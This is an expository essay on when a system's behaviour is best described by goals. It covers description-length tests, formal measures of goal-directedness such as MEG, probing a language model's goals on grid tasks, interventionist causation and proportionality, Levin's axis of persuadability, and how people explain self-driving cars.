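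### Description length

Suppose a sender has a full record of what a system did and wants to pass it to a receiver in as few bits as possible. She can list every event. Alternatively, she can send a model that gives a probability for each possible event, followed by whatever the receiver still needs to reconstruct the record. The description length is the sum of the two parts:

*L*(model) + *L*(data, given the model)

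An event to which the model gives probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits to encode. An event with a probability of one quarter takes 2 bits, a certain event takes none, and an event with a probability near zero takes many.

Adding detail to a model makes the model longer, so the total message gets shorter only if the detail captures something that recurs in the data. Ascribing a belief and a desire to the lectern only lengthens the message. Preferring the shortest total is a form of Occam's razor. In Bayesian terms, if a model that takes *L* bits to state has a prior probability of 2⁻ᴸ, the model with the shortest total also has the highest posterior probability.

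### Where the two-part test comes from

Description length gives a two-part test for a goal-based description. Naming the goal must shorten the account of the system's behaviour, and no account that omits goals may be equally short. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, arrived at this test in two blog posts in the autumn of 2008.

In a comment on Yudkowsky's *Optimization* (2008), the economist Robin Hanson pointed out that any behaviour might count as pursuing some preferences, unless the observer starts with a narrow idea of which preferences are possible. He added that this seemed to cause little trouble in practice. Yudkowsky replied that an observer should believe in a system's preferences in the same cases where a sender would describe them to keep a message short. The preferences have to let the observer predict outcomes in advance, or at least find some outcomes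 more surprising than others. He suggested that there is little trouble in practice because most things that people describe in this way keep their preferences for longer than anyone watches them, and things of the same kind, such as humans, often have similar preferences.

Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (27 October 2008) contains both parts of the test. First, a message about what a mind wants and how powerful it is should shorten the total description of later events. Second, "there can't be a better description that averts the need to talk about optimization". Read literally, the second part still allows a goal-based description when one without goals is equally short. The stricter wording, which rejects the goal-based description in a tie, makes more sense, because a goal-based description assumes that the system chooses sensibly, and an observer shouldn't assume that unless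 doing so shortens the description.

His example of a failure is a coin that always comes up heads. "It wants to come up heads" predicts every toss, but so does "it always comes up heads". According to Yudkowsky, a goal-based description does better when people can disturb a system enough to make its intermediate steps unpredictable while its final outcome stays predictable. If nobody knows the preferences beforehand, the observer has to use some of the evidence to infer them, and the remaining predictions must also make up for the evidence used. The second part of the test depends on the observer. Yudkowsky allows that a powerful enough mind, like Nozick's Martians, would not need to describe the system by its goals.

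### A vehicle on a grid

In an invented example, a vehicle drives on a 16-by-16 grid. An observer records ten runs of eight moves, each north, south, east or west. The sender and the receiver both have a map of the obstacles and know where each run starts, so the sender only needs to send the moves. Without any model, each move takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and the record takes 10 × 8 × 2 = 160 bits.

In list mode, an operator uploads one list of eight moves and the vehicle repeats it from ten different squares. The list takes 8 × 2 = 16 bits and predicts all 80 moves, so the sender has nothing more to send. If she describes the runs by their goals instead, she has to name ten different final squares. Naming one square out of 256 takes log₂ 256 = 8 bits, so the destinations alone take 80 bits. She could instead state one goal for all ten runs, such as finishing three squares east and five north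 of the start. But the receiver would also need a planner, a program that turns a goal into moves. If the planner takes 40 bits to state, it is longer than the whole list.

In site mode, the operator uploads one destination, and the vehicle finds its own way there around the obstacles from ten different squares. Suppose that 76 of the 80 moves are the ones the planner would make. The model gives the planned move a probability of 0.9 and divides the remaining 0.1 equally among the other three directions. The account then costs:

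- 8 bits for the site
- 40 bits for the planner (an assumption)
- 76 × −log₂ 0.9 = 76 × 0.152 ≈ 11.6 bits for the planned moves
- 4 × −log₂ (0.1 ÷ 3) = 4 × 4.907 ≈ 19.6 bits for the unplanned moves

The moves together take about 31 bits to encode, and the whole account takes about 79, roughly half as many as the plain record. The four unplanned moves take more bits than the other seventy-six combined.

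| Account | List mode | Site mode |
|---|---|---|
| Plain record | 160 bits | 160 bits |
| One list of eight moves | 16 bits | no saving |
| A site for each run, plus planner | at least 120 bits | not needed |
| One site for all runs, plus planner | does not fit | about 79 bits |

The saving depends on having enough data. Describing the site and the planner takes 48 bits however short the record is, and each move saves about 1.6 bits. So the goal-based description becomes shorter overall only after the vehicle has made about thirty moves, near the end of its fourth run.

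The second part of the test also requires a search for rival descriptions that leave out goals. A list of moves won't work in site mode, because the starting squares differ. A more serious rival is a table that gives a direction for each square the vehicle crossed, at 2 bits a square. Encoding the unplanned moves would take about as many bits with the table as with the planner, so the table gives a shorter description if it takes fewer than 48 bits, or 24 squares. That could happen if all ten runs converged on one corridor. If the routes are more spread out, the table is longer, and the goal passes both parts.

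The vehicle has the same wheels, motors and computer in both modes, and only the operator's command differs. Yet including a goal in the description wastes bits in list mode and halves the length of the message in site mode. Real rovers accept both kinds of command, so whether a goal-based description is warranted for them also depends on which kind they are following.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the comparison into a probability. In their framework, a system receives an input *x* and returns an output *y* at each step. A device is a rule that goes directly from the history of inputs and outputs to probabilities for the next output. They describe an agent by a utility function *u*, which scores histories, and assume that it takes a best action for *u* except for a certain proportion of errors. The observer doesn't know which device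 or which agent might be in front of him, so he averages over all the candidates, with a weight *w* for each:

*M*_device(*y* | *x*) = Σ_*d* *w*_*d* · *d*(*y* | *x*)

*M*_agent(*y* | *x*) = Σ_*u* *w*_*u* · π_*u*(*y* | *x*)

Here *d*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that device *d* gives to the observed outputs, and π_*u*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that an agent with utility function *u* gives to them. If the observer starts with even odds, the probability that the system is an agent is

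*P*(agent | *x*, *y*) = *M*_agent ÷ (*M*_agent + *M*_device).

This is equivalent to comparing description lengths, because the negative logarithm of each average is a message length. The odds in favour of an agent double for every bit by which the agent message is shorter.

Orseau and colleagues tried the formula on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each candidate agent had the goal of reaching one of the balloons. Each candidate device's next move depended on its last move and the contents of the square ahead. They steered the triangle themselves and computed the length of each message in nats, which use natural logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits), with a shorter message meaning a better description.

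| Path of the triangle | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Heads for magenta, then turns to green (agents with one fixed goal) | 64.5 | 92.1 |
| Same path (agents that can switch goals) | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

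The triangle also counted as a device when it turned at every wall. The rule "turn when there is a wall in front" describes its path without a goal, though an observer might want to say that it was avoiding walls. The detour to the blue balloon shows that a system can count as an agent without being efficient, since reaching a remote balloon at all is hard to explain without a goal.

These results agree with common sense, but they are more a check on the formula than a discovery about any system, because the experimenters chose both the paths and the candidate goals. For the random path, a plain record of the 100 moves takes 100 × ln 4 ≈ 138.6 nats, and neither description is shorter. The formula still gives a probability of 0.92 that the triangle is a device, because it allows only two answers. An observer who wants to apply Yudkowsky's test has to add the plain record as a third option.

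### How the choice of prior affects the result

The path that turned from magenta to green shows that the classification depends heavily on which candidates the observer admits. The triangle is classified as a device if agents must have fixed goals, but as an agent if they can change goals, even though its moves are the same. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence and present their result as a subjective probability that reflects the observer's background knowledge.

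The weights matter as much as the candidates. A general method is to include every device that a computer program could describe and to weight each by 2⁻ᴸ, where *L* is the length of its program in bits. Ray Solomonoff proposed this kind of prior in the 1960s. Its advantage is that a wrong initial weight shifts the comparison by only a fixed number of bits, which a long enough record will outweigh. But some of those programs contain a planner, so a device can imitate any agent if its program is a fixed number of bits longer. The agent's lead can't exceed that number, however long the record becomes.

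One way to avoid this is to use a prior that also penalises computation time, which lowers the weight of a device that does a lot of planning. Orseau and colleagues' framework does not penalise agents for the time they spend planning, so this change favours agents and may make everything look like one. They suggest compensating by penalising goals more heavily, for example by weighting a utility function of length *L* by 2⁻²ᴸ instead of 2⁻ᴸ.

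That fix is arbitrary, but the dependence on priors matters more in some cases than in others. In site mode, the goal beats the plain record as long as the planner takes less than about 120 bits, so an observer who assigned it 60 bits instead of 40 would reach the same conclusion. In list mode, giving each run a separate destination wouldn't beat the plain record even if the planner took no bits. The number of bits assigned to the planner matters most when the competing descriptions are close in length, as they are when the routes cross about 24 squares. The thermostat is another close case. Orseau and colleagues consider it borderline because "start heating below the set temperature" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple.

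### A goal for every deterministic machine

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) ask which systems act optimally for at least one combination of beliefs and goal. They represent a system's behaviour by a policy, which gives the probabilities of its actions after any sequence of inputs and past actions. They represent its supposed mental state by a "teleo-environment", an imaginary world that responds to each action with a sensor reading and a signal of success or no success, which the system never sees. A policy is optimal for a teleo-environment if no other policy is more likely to achieve success at least once. An observer may then describe the system as believing that it lives in that imaginary world and wanting success there, whether or not that world resembles its real surroundings.

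The framework is purely mathematical, and McGregor and colleagues report no experiments. They prove that the ascribed beliefs can change sensibly over time. If a policy is optimal for one teleo-environment, then after a new action and sensor reading it is optimal for an updated one. The update follows Bayes' rule, except that the system must also reason as if it had not yet succeeded. Success needs to happen only once, so the system's further actions matter only if it hasn't happened already.

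A second theorem shows that every deterministic policy is the only optimal policy for some teleo-environment. The proof uses a world in which a single departure from the policy destroys all chance of success. The vehicle in list mode, for example, would have to believe that one wrong turn ruins everything. Behaving optimally for some goal therefore doesn't distinguish agents from other deterministic systems, and McGregor and colleagues regard this as a challenge for the approach of Orseau and colleagues.

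Description length can meet the challenge in this example. To state the contrived goal, the sender has to list the eight moves, which takes 16 bits, and then add that the vehicle believes it must make them. This message is always longer than the list alone, so the goal fails both the comparison with the list and the stricter rule about ties. McGregor and colleagues doubt that such an attribution would ever be fruitful. They acknowledge that their framework can't yet rank one attribution above another, and suspect that the ranking will depend on the limits on a system's memory and reasoning.

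### Scoring a goal against chance

The measure in MacDermott, Fox and colleagues' *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) makes no attempt to classify systems. It gives the extent to which a particular goal predicts a system's decisions better than chance. MacDermott and colleagues call it maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. The observer first picks out the system's decisions and a utility function *U* that depends on their effects. For each level of utility the system could achieve on average, he finds the policy that achieves it while being as random as possible in every other respect. These policies cover every degree of competence, so a clumsy system can still count as pursuing *U*. He then takes the policy *q* that best predicts what the system does:

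MEG_*U* = max_*q* E[ Σ ( log *q*(*d* | *s*) − log(1/*n*) ) ]

The sum runs over the decisions, *d* is the option taken, *s* is the information available at the time, *n* is the number of options, and E is the average over the system's actual behaviour.

MacDermott and colleagues illustrate the formula with a mouse that sees cheese on its left or its right and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best *q* gives the direction of the cheese a probability of 0.8. Its average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50, compared with ln ½ ≈ −0.69 for a random guess, so MEG is 0.19 nats. For a mouse that always goes towards the cheese, MEG is 0.69 nats, the maximum for a choice between two options. MEG would be zero if nothing the mouse did could affect whether it got the cheese.

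They tested the measure in a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares, where the system has to reach a corner without falling off a cliff while wind sometimes pushes it off course. As they made its actions more random, MEG fell towards zero. They then enlarged the target from one square to as many as four, and MEG for the official goal fell again, because success by accident had become easier. But when they used a neural network to search for the utility function that fitted best, MEG stayed high. The system always headed for the nearest target squares, so a narrower goal than the official one predicted its behaviour better.

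Unlike the two-part test, MEG compares a goal only with chance, so a coin that always comes up heads would get the maximum score for a utility function that rewards heads. MEG also leaves out the bits needed to state the goal and the planner. In site mode, it would give the goal a score of something like the 129 bits saved on the moves, whereas the saving is 81 bits when the whole message is counted. MEG is therefore useful for comparing how strongly two systems pursue a given goal, but an observer deciding whether to mention the goal at all still has to count the rest of the message.

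MEG does not penalise complicated goals, so it needs another defence against goals tailored to fit the system's behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues recommend choosing outcome variables that exclude the system's own actions. If a utility function can refer directly to those actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, which is why they see little point in measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces. The choice of variables therefore affects MEG's result much as the choice of prior affects the result in Orseau and colleagues' method. If the observer leaves out the variable the system is pursuing, the score may be misleadingly low.

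### Several goals for the same behaviour

Each of these methods assumes something about how a system gets from its goals to its actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who doesn't know how rational the system is. They split a policy π into a reward function *R*, which represents the system's goals, and a planner *p*, which turns any reward function into a policy and contains all the system's biases. A pair fits the behaviour if *p*(*R*) = π. They assume the observer already knows the whole policy, so watching for longer wouldn't help identify the right pair.

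Every reward function then fits every policy, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always produces π. Simplicity looks like the obvious way to exclude such a planner, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it does the opposite. Short programs can turn the policy itself into any of three degenerate pairs:

- a reward that is always zero, with a planner that always produces π
- a reward for doing whatever π does, with a planner that takes the greatest immediate reward
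- a penalty for doing whatever π does, with a planner that takes the greatest immediate penalty

No planner-reward pair can be much simpler than the policy π, because applying the planner to the reward gives π. The degenerate pairs are therefore close to the minimum complexity. A realistic account of a person's preferences and biases contains more information than the policy alone, so they expect it to be more complex.

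The realistic account can also be reversed without changing the policy, by reversing both the reward and the planner. In the reversed account of site mode, the vehicle wants to stay as far from the site as possible and is as bad as possible at getting what it wants. This account adds only a few bits to the 79 and predicts the moves equally well. MEG doesn't distinguish the two accounts either, since it gives a utility function and its negative the same score.

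Both accounts predict the same next move, so the ambiguity is harmless if prediction is the only aim. It matters to someone who wants to help the system achieve its goal. It also matters to an engineer who replaces the planner with a better one, because on the mirror-image account the improved vehicle would drive away from the site. The two-part test can therefore justify using a goal for prediction without establishing which goal to help the system achieve.

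Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding what they call normative assumptions, which the observer can't derive from the evidence. One might be that a planner doesn't systematically choose the worst option. They note that people often agree about when somebody is being irrational, and infer that people must share many of these assumptions. They also concede that their argument needs a "reasonable" programming language, since somebody could design a language in which the correct pair has the shortest program. An observer would have to know the correct pair to design that language, so this exception doesn't help him much. If a vehicle's planner is documented, however, he can resolve the ambiguity by reading the documentation.

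### New situations

A description that fits ten runs may fail on the eleventh. Suppose there is a bright rock at the site. "Drive to this square" and "drive to the brightest rock" are about equally long and predict the same 80 moves, so the observer can tell which is right only if somebody moves the rock. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG has the same limit, since it measures how well a goal predicts behaviour under the conditions in which it was measured. They suggest that deliberately changing those conditions might separate true goals from spurious ones that were only correlated with them, but leave this to future work.

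In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's model GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a grid and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. Reflecting or rotating the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference to its performance. This is good evidence against explaining that performance by memorised layouts or a preference for one direction.

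In grid experiments by Arghal and colleagues, "It wants to reach the goal square" describes most of the model's moves well but misses its tendency to collect keys it doesn't need. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run, and 98.7 per cent of its moves were optimal. When the door was removed, which made the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves went towards it. In another grid, which had two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the model collected the key in 67.3 per cent of runs. The grids with doors could not have revealed this tendency, because the model needed the key to reach the goal, and an observer could reasonably conclude that it wanted the key only for that purpose.

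Descriptions that don't mention goals carry this risk too. In site mode, a table of directions makes no prediction for a square the vehicle has never crossed. If somebody puts a boulder on the usual route, the table predicts that the vehicle will drive into it, while the planner predicts a detour. A goal-based description applies to more new situations than its rivals, so there are more cases in which it could be wrong and an observer could test it. But it also works only within a limited range of situations, and an observer can't tell where that range ends from a short message about past behaviour.

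An observer can explore the range by fixing the description, then choosing conditions in which rival goals predict different moves, as Arghal and colleagues did by removing the door. They report that, in principle, such experiments can identify a system's goal completely, but only if the system sees its whole environment, maximises its utility perfectly and carries its goal over to every new environment, and the observer is free to design those environments. They think these strong assumptions are unlikely to hold for language models. They also cite a proof by Bellot and colleagues (2025) that differences between a system's internal picture of the world and the world itself limit what anyone can infer about its goals from behaviour.

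Arghal and colleagues looked for that internal picture using probes, which are small models trained to read information from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map with the approximate positions of the model and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with it. Such a map helps an observer interpret wrong turns, which behaviour alone leaves ambiguous. If a wrong turn on the real grid is a sensible move on the network's internal map, the observer should correct the ascribed beliefs and keep the goal. However, a successful probe shows only that the information is present. To find out whether the network uses it, an experimenter has to change the internal map and see whether the moves change too.

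## How the purpose decides between descriptions

An engineer who wants to correct the network's wrong turns needs that last experiment, but an observer who only wants to predict the next move on a grid does not. The two may need different descriptions of the network even if they agree about everything it does. This suggests that we can't say which description of a system is best until we know what the description is for.

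An observer can reject some descriptions, such as an account of a toaster's beliefs, without knowing the purpose. One description dominates another if it does at least as well for every purpose and better for at least one, and the dominated description can be discarded. The purpose decides only between the descriptions that are left. The people who play against a chess computer, redesign it and repair it each need a different description, and choosing the one that does best on average across their three jobs would help none of them.

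People often describe a system without stating their purpose. *Making the “stance” explicit*, a blog post about Dennett's three stances, discusses the remark that the language model GPT is "just a text predictor". The remark is correct as a design description of a model trained only to predict text. But "just" implies that nobody needs any other description, and a listener can't judge that without knowing what the speaker wants to predict or change. Even when the purpose is stated, there may be no good description. The same post claims that none of the three stances explains the patterns of large flocks of birds well, although simulations in which each bird follows a few rules about its neighbours offer a partial mechanistic explanation.

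### What a purpose settles

Six factors connect a purpose to a choice of description, and the first is the question being asked. Suppose a neighbour's kitchen light is on at three in the morning, and someone asks why. A physical answer might be that current is flowing through the bulb, a design answer that the switch has a timer, and a mental-state answer that the neighbour wants to feed the baby. All three may be true, but someone worried about the neighbour learns nothing from the first.

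The choice of description also depends on which interventions are available. If a dog barks at the postman every morning, an owner with a bag of treats needs to know what the dog wants and what it has learned to expect. A vet who can prescribe a sedative needs to know the dog's weight and the condition of its heart and liver.

A description is also reliable only when its assumptions hold, so the choice depends on whether the system is within its normal working range. When a man with diabetes becomes irritable and stubborn at lunch, a friend would normally ask what had annoyed him. But if his blood sugar has fallen too low, giving him fruit juice will help more than asking about his reasons.

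The best description of a system can change within seconds, depending on how precise a prediction we need and how far ahead we are predicting. When a cyclist on her way to work hits a patch of ice, we can use her speed, her weight and the angle of the bicycle to predict where she will be in half a second, and her wish to get to work is almost no help. But that wish is a much better guide than those physical details to where she will be in half an hour.

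Time and information are often limited. A driver at a junction has perhaps two seconds to decide whether an oncoming car will turn. She can see it slowing down and indicating but can't inspect its brakes, so she asks what the other driver is trying to do. If the cars collide, an investigator with the wreckage and six months to work can give a mechanistic explanation.

Finally, the choice depends on how much harm an error could do. Someone who presses the button for a lift can rely on a design description (it comes when called), because if he is wrong he can take the stairs. An inspector who certifies the same lift for a year needs a physical description, including measurements of the wear on the cable, because an error could injure passengers.

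Time pressure and the risk of a serious mistake can favour different descriptions. Paramedics have little time, but their mistakes may be fatal. They rely on rules such as "give sugar to a confused diabetic who can still swallow", which other people worked out from the mechanism when they had more time.

### Explanation by intervention

The philosopher James Woodward's theory of causation helps explain why the available interventions matter so much. In *Downward Causation and Levels*, he holds that X causes Y when some possible intervention on X would change Y in a regular way. X and Y are variables, such as whether a patient receives penicillin (X) and whether he recovers within two weeks (Y).

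Eronen's *Interventionism for the Intentional Stance* requires an intervention on X to be solely responsible for the change in X. The intervention must not affect Y by any route that bypasses X, and it must not be correlated with other causes of Y. Randomised trials are designed to meet these conditions. If the nurses who give the penicillin also clean those patients' wounds, and nobody cleans the other group's wounds, a difference in recovery doesn't show that the penicillin worked.

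On this view, an explanation answers questions about what would have happened if things had been different. *Quantifying proportionality and the limits of higher-level causation and explanation* (Gebharter, 2023) ranks one generalisation as more explanatory than another if it answers a wider range of these questions.

Eronen applies the theory to beliefs. Jim says he is going to get some coffee, and Jane predicts he will walk to the kitchen, where he believes there is a fresh pot. If somebody persuaded him that the pot was empty, he would probably go to the cafeteria instead, so his belief makes a difference to where he goes. Psychologists intervene in this way in misinformation experiments. They show people a video of a pickpocket in a black hat and later tell some of them that the hat was red. Those people then tend to report a red hat. If the researchers assign enough people to the groups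 at random, the misinformation is the likely cause.

An objector may say that Jim's brain does all the causing and his belief does none. The theory originally required changing the belief while holding everything else fixed, which is impossible because any change to his belief also changes something in his brain. Eronen and others relax that requirement for variables that have a non-causal connection to the one being changed, such as the brain states that make up a belief. Without this exception, the theory would imply that a newspaper's editorial policy could never affect how people vote, because nobody could change the policy while holding fixed everything it consists of.

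Michael Baumgartner replies that the relaxed rule makes beliefs causes by stipulation. Eronen answers that many combinations of brain states can realise the same belief, and only research can show whether a higher-level variable captures their effects. If most combinations lead to the same behaviour, the belief is a more stable guide to that behaviour than any single brain state. This answer is convincing because the research could instead find that the combinations lead to different behaviours.

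Woodward likewise requires that all, or nearly all, ways of setting X to a given value have the same effect on Y. Temperature meets this condition, because heating a sealed container of gas to 50 degrees produces the same pressure however the molecules share the energy. Total cholesterol doesn't meet it, because a diet can raise the total through either the kind that clogs arteries or the kind that doesn't. Beliefs can also fail it. A man who believes a meeting is off will stay at home if his manager told him so, but he may go in to check if he only heard a rumour. To predict what he will do, an observer has to take into account how sure he is.

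### Neither too detailed nor too coarse

A system's behaviour usually has many causes we could cite, at different levels of detail. Stephen Yablo proposed in 1992 that a cause should be proportional to its effect, meaning that it should include everything that matters to the effect and nothing else. Woodward (2021), in *Proportionality*, discusses Yablo's example of Sophie, a pigeon trained to peck only at red targets. Sophie sees a scarlet target and pecks. It seems better to say that she pecked because the target was red than because it was scarlet, since she would have pecked at crimson too. Saying that she pecked because it was coloured is too broad, since she ignores blue targets.

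Yablo went further and held that it is false to state the cause as "scarlet". Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober object with a case from arithmetic. Suppose Y depends on X, and Y is 6 when X is either 3 or 22. Somebody sets X to 3, and Y becomes 6. Setting X to 3 surely caused this, although setting it to 22 would have had the same effect.

Woodward agrees and distinguishes two faults that Yablo's rule treats as one. "Coloured" is false because it implies that Sophie would peck at a blue target. "Scarlet" is true but omits that she would also peck at other shades of red. Omission is a matter of degree, so a proportional cause is better than a disproportionate one but is not the only true one.

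Avoiding omissions does not by itself favour higher-level descriptions, because a detailed chart of Sophie's response to every shade also omits nothing. Kinney and Lombrozo illustrate this with a light bulb in *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality*. A dial with ten positions, five of which turn the bulb on, gives as much control over it as an ordinary switch, so the two are equally proportional on Woodward's measure.

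The case for the simpler variable comes from what Woodward calls conditional independence or irrelevance. Given that the target is red, its shade makes no further difference to whether Sophie pecks. Similarly, given the temperature of a gas, the energies of the individual molecules make almost no further difference to its pressure. *Explanatory Autonomy* (Woodward 2018) makes this idea central to its account of how far higher-level explanations can stand on their own. Someone explaining the pecking or the pressure may therefore leave out the shade or the molecules, even if she knows all about them.

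A higher-level description can be better even for someone who knows the physics. Suppose an engineer has a complete record of the transistors in Dennett's chess computer. "It didn't take the knight because its transistors were in this state" is true, but like the Martians' account of the stockbroker, it leaves out what could have been different without changing the outcome. From "It didn't take the knight because it would have lost a rook", she can learn what would have changed the move. If she protects the rook and the computer then takes the knight, she has confirmed the explanation. But if she wants to know why the machine overheated during that move, she needs to know what the transistors were doing, and the rook is irrelevant. Whether a detail is relevant depends on the effect she wants to explain, which depends on her purpose.

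Even for one effect, the higher-level variables may make only some of the detail irrelevant, which *Autonomy generalised* calls partial autonomy. For example, if we know a human player's beliefs and goals, most facts about his brain are irrelevant to his next move, but it probably still matters if he hasn't slept for two days.

Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, argues that Woodward's theory picks the wrong level, recommending explanations that are either too detailed or so general that they are virtually vacuous. Sophie's case shows how either could happen. If the experimenter compares only scarlet and blue targets, "scarlet rather than blue" matches Sophie's behaviour perfectly, and there is no reason to prefer "red". If the experimenter counts everything that could make Sophie peck, including an electrode in her brain, the description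 that leaves out the fewest of these causes is "something happened that was enough to make her peck".

The difficulty is real if the variables have to come from the theory alone, but they can come from a person's purpose instead. A trainer who will paint the targets for the next experiment wants to know which paints will work, so she has a reason to include crimson and ignore electrodes. Her purpose makes proportionality usable for her, though it still isn't a rule that picks the right level for everyone.

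Kinney and Lombrozo think that purposes also matter because people sometimes do well to leave out relevant information. To adapt their example with invented figures, suppose that the lifetime risk of lung cancer is 1 per cent for non-smokers, 15 per cent for smokers of one brand and 16 per cent for smokers of another. A model that distinguishes the brands captures more of what the risk depends on. But someone who would quit smoking at either level of risk doesn't need to know the brand for that decision, whereas a regulator comparing cigarettes would.

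Woodward holds that proportionality serves the aims of manipulation and control but does not depend on interests peculiar to individuals. Kinney and Lombrozo doubt that anyone can separate the two, since even "smoking causes lung cancer" is valuable because people want to prevent cancer. Woodward replies that he meant proportionality as an ideal that applies other things being equal. The two positions are more compatible than they may seem, because a smoker and a regulator can differ in how much they need to know about what the risk depends on, even though it depends on the same things for both.

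### The axis of persuadability

The biologist Michael Levin ranks systems by the kind of intervention that works on them. Levin (2022), in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, calls this ranking the "axis of persuadability" and marks four points along it:

- A mechanical clock responds only to changes in its hardware, and anyone who wants to change its behaviour has to know in detail how it works.
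- A simple homeostatic circuit, such as a thermostat, has a setting that stands for its goal. People who can read and change the setting need not know how the circuit reaches it.
- An animal also learns from rewards and punishments. Its trainer need not know how it adjusts its goals in the light of experience, because it does that for itself.
- A human being can change plans and values after hearing a reasoned argument, which takes very little energy to deliver.

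Levin argues that an experimenter has to find a system's place on the "spectrum of persuadability" by trying different interventions and seeing which gives the most prediction and control for the least effort and knowledge. The system's material and origin don't show where it belongs. Someone who places a thermostat too far along the spectrum credits it with hopes and dreams, which don't help anyone control it. If they don't place an animal far enough along, they may try to control its muscles one by one when a reward would have worked. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Michael Levin*, he says he likes the spectrum's name because it reflects an engineering approach.

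Levin also cautions that the axis does not represent evolutionary progress, and that an estimate of a system's intelligence reflects the observer's limits as much as the system itself.

A more serious difficulty is that one system can occupy several positions. A doctor may persuade a patient to have an operation, but persuasion won't heal his appendix. A therapist may treat his fear of dogs by gradual exposure after arguments have failed. Levin partly allows for this when he makes the result depend on the "way of relating to that system". The position then depends on both the system and the task, and calling a human being highly persuadable summarizes many different results.

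An experimenter can also mistake a trigger for a reason. Suppose a voice-controlled door opens when a visitor says, "Please open, because it is raining." The visitor might think he has persuaded it, but the door responds only to the word "open" and would also open if he said, "Don't open, because there is a fire." Levin says that persuasion requires a system to be moved by arguments and not merely triggered by signals. To test for that, an experimenter has to change the reasons while keeping the key words, and then do the reverse.

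Levin's axis is less helpful for pure prediction. Nobody can reward, persuade or rewire Jupiter, yet astronomers can predict its position years ahead from physics. The axis is a good guide for people who want to change a system, and they should apply it to the particular change they have in mind.

### What a better prediction is worth

Sometimes two descriptions answer the same question, and one is more accurate but takes more work. In an invented example, an operator has to predict whether a machine will handle a new job correctly. An intentional prediction is right 90 per cent of the time and costs almost nothing. A mechanistic prediction is right 99 per cent of the time and takes 40 hours. If a wrong prediction costs *C* hours, the expected costs are:

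- intentional: 0.10 × *C*
- mechanistic: 40 + 0.01 × *C*

The mechanistic prediction saves time on average only if 0.09 × *C* is greater than 40, so an error has to lose the operator more than about 444 hours. The extra work isn't worthwhile if an error would lose him a day, but it is if an error would destroy something that took a year, or about 2,000 working hours, to build.

This threshold varies a lot with the number of predictions and the accuracy of the intentional description. If the same 40 hours of study would support 100 predictions, the threshold falls to about 4.4 hours per error. This is one reason manufacturers study mechanisms that their customers can ignore. If the new job lies outside the intentional description's working range and that description's accuracy drops to 60 per cent, while the mechanistic prediction stays as accurate as before, the threshold is 40 ÷ 0.39, or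 about 103 hours per error.

The operator can also save effort by investigating only the doubtful cases. Suppose he can pick out one job in ten as unusual, and half of his wrong intentional predictions concern those jobs. His predictions are then wrong for 50 per cent of the unusual jobs and about 5.6 per cent of the rest. Investigating an unusual job is worthwhile if an error wastes more than about 82 hours. For an ordinary job, the threshold is about 880 hours.

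These calculations leave out two things. Greater accuracy doesn't help if the operator would do the same whatever the prediction, as with the smoker who would give up either brand. The operator also has to know how accurate each method is, which is hardest in new conditions, where it matters most.

### Explaining a self-driving car

When the purpose is to explain a machine to its users, it helps to know which explanations people like. Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025) investigated this in two stages in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*. They made 14 short animations of traffic seen from above, and people had to explain the behaviour of a blue car in each. In one, the car slows down before a right turn because a building blocks its view, then stops for pedestrians at a crossing.

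In the first stage, 54 people each watched seven animations and responded to four prompts. They described what the car did and explained why it took these actions rather than others to reach its goal (purpose), how the scene influenced it (mechanism), and what changes to the scene would make it act differently (counterfactual). In the second stage, 382 other people rated the 986 usable answers to the purpose, mechanism and counterfactual prompts. Each person rated 13 explanations of one scene, and the researchers averaged the scores for satisfaction, completeness and detail into one measure of quality.

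Raters liked the answers to the purpose and mechanism prompts about equally, and rated both slightly above the counterfactual answers, with regression coefficients of 0.09 for purpose and 0.10 for mechanism. The experiment therefore does not show that people prefer purposes to mechanisms. The counterfactual answers' slightly lower ratings may be partly due to their prompt, which asked for changes to the scene rather than reasons for the car's actions.

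The raters also judged how far each explanation concerned the car's goals, desires or intentions, and this score predicted quality better than the scores for other road users or for the road layout and traffic laws. The same was true of explanations written in answer to the other prompts. Most explanations (73 per cent) combined at least two kinds. Even when the prompt asked only for a description, 38 per cent of the answers used wording that implied a purpose, such as "waited to let" somebody cross. These results suggest that people like to hear what the car was trying to do as well as what influenced it. But the same people scored both quality and purpose, so someone who liked an explanation may have marked it generously on everything.

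Gyevnar and colleagues told half of the writers that the blue car was self-driving and the other half only that it was a car. This made no detectable difference to how good or how purposive their explanations seemed, which suggests that people write about a machine's goals as readily as a driver's. The result is weaker evidence about readers, because the rating questions always called the car self-driving.

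A satisfying explanation may still be a poor basis for prediction. Gyevnar and colleagues measured only opinions, and they leave open whether the explanations people liked would help them predict the car. They cite earlier studies of simpler systems in which counterfactual explanations did better for both satisfaction and prediction. In one, by Lenart Celar and Ruth Byrne, a program judged whether drivers were over the legal alcohol limit, and people found "if the person had drunk 3 units, they would be below the limit" more satisfying than a statement of the cause. A single counterfactual nearly reveals the one simple rule that decides that case, but a car's behaviour in traffic depends on far more factors.

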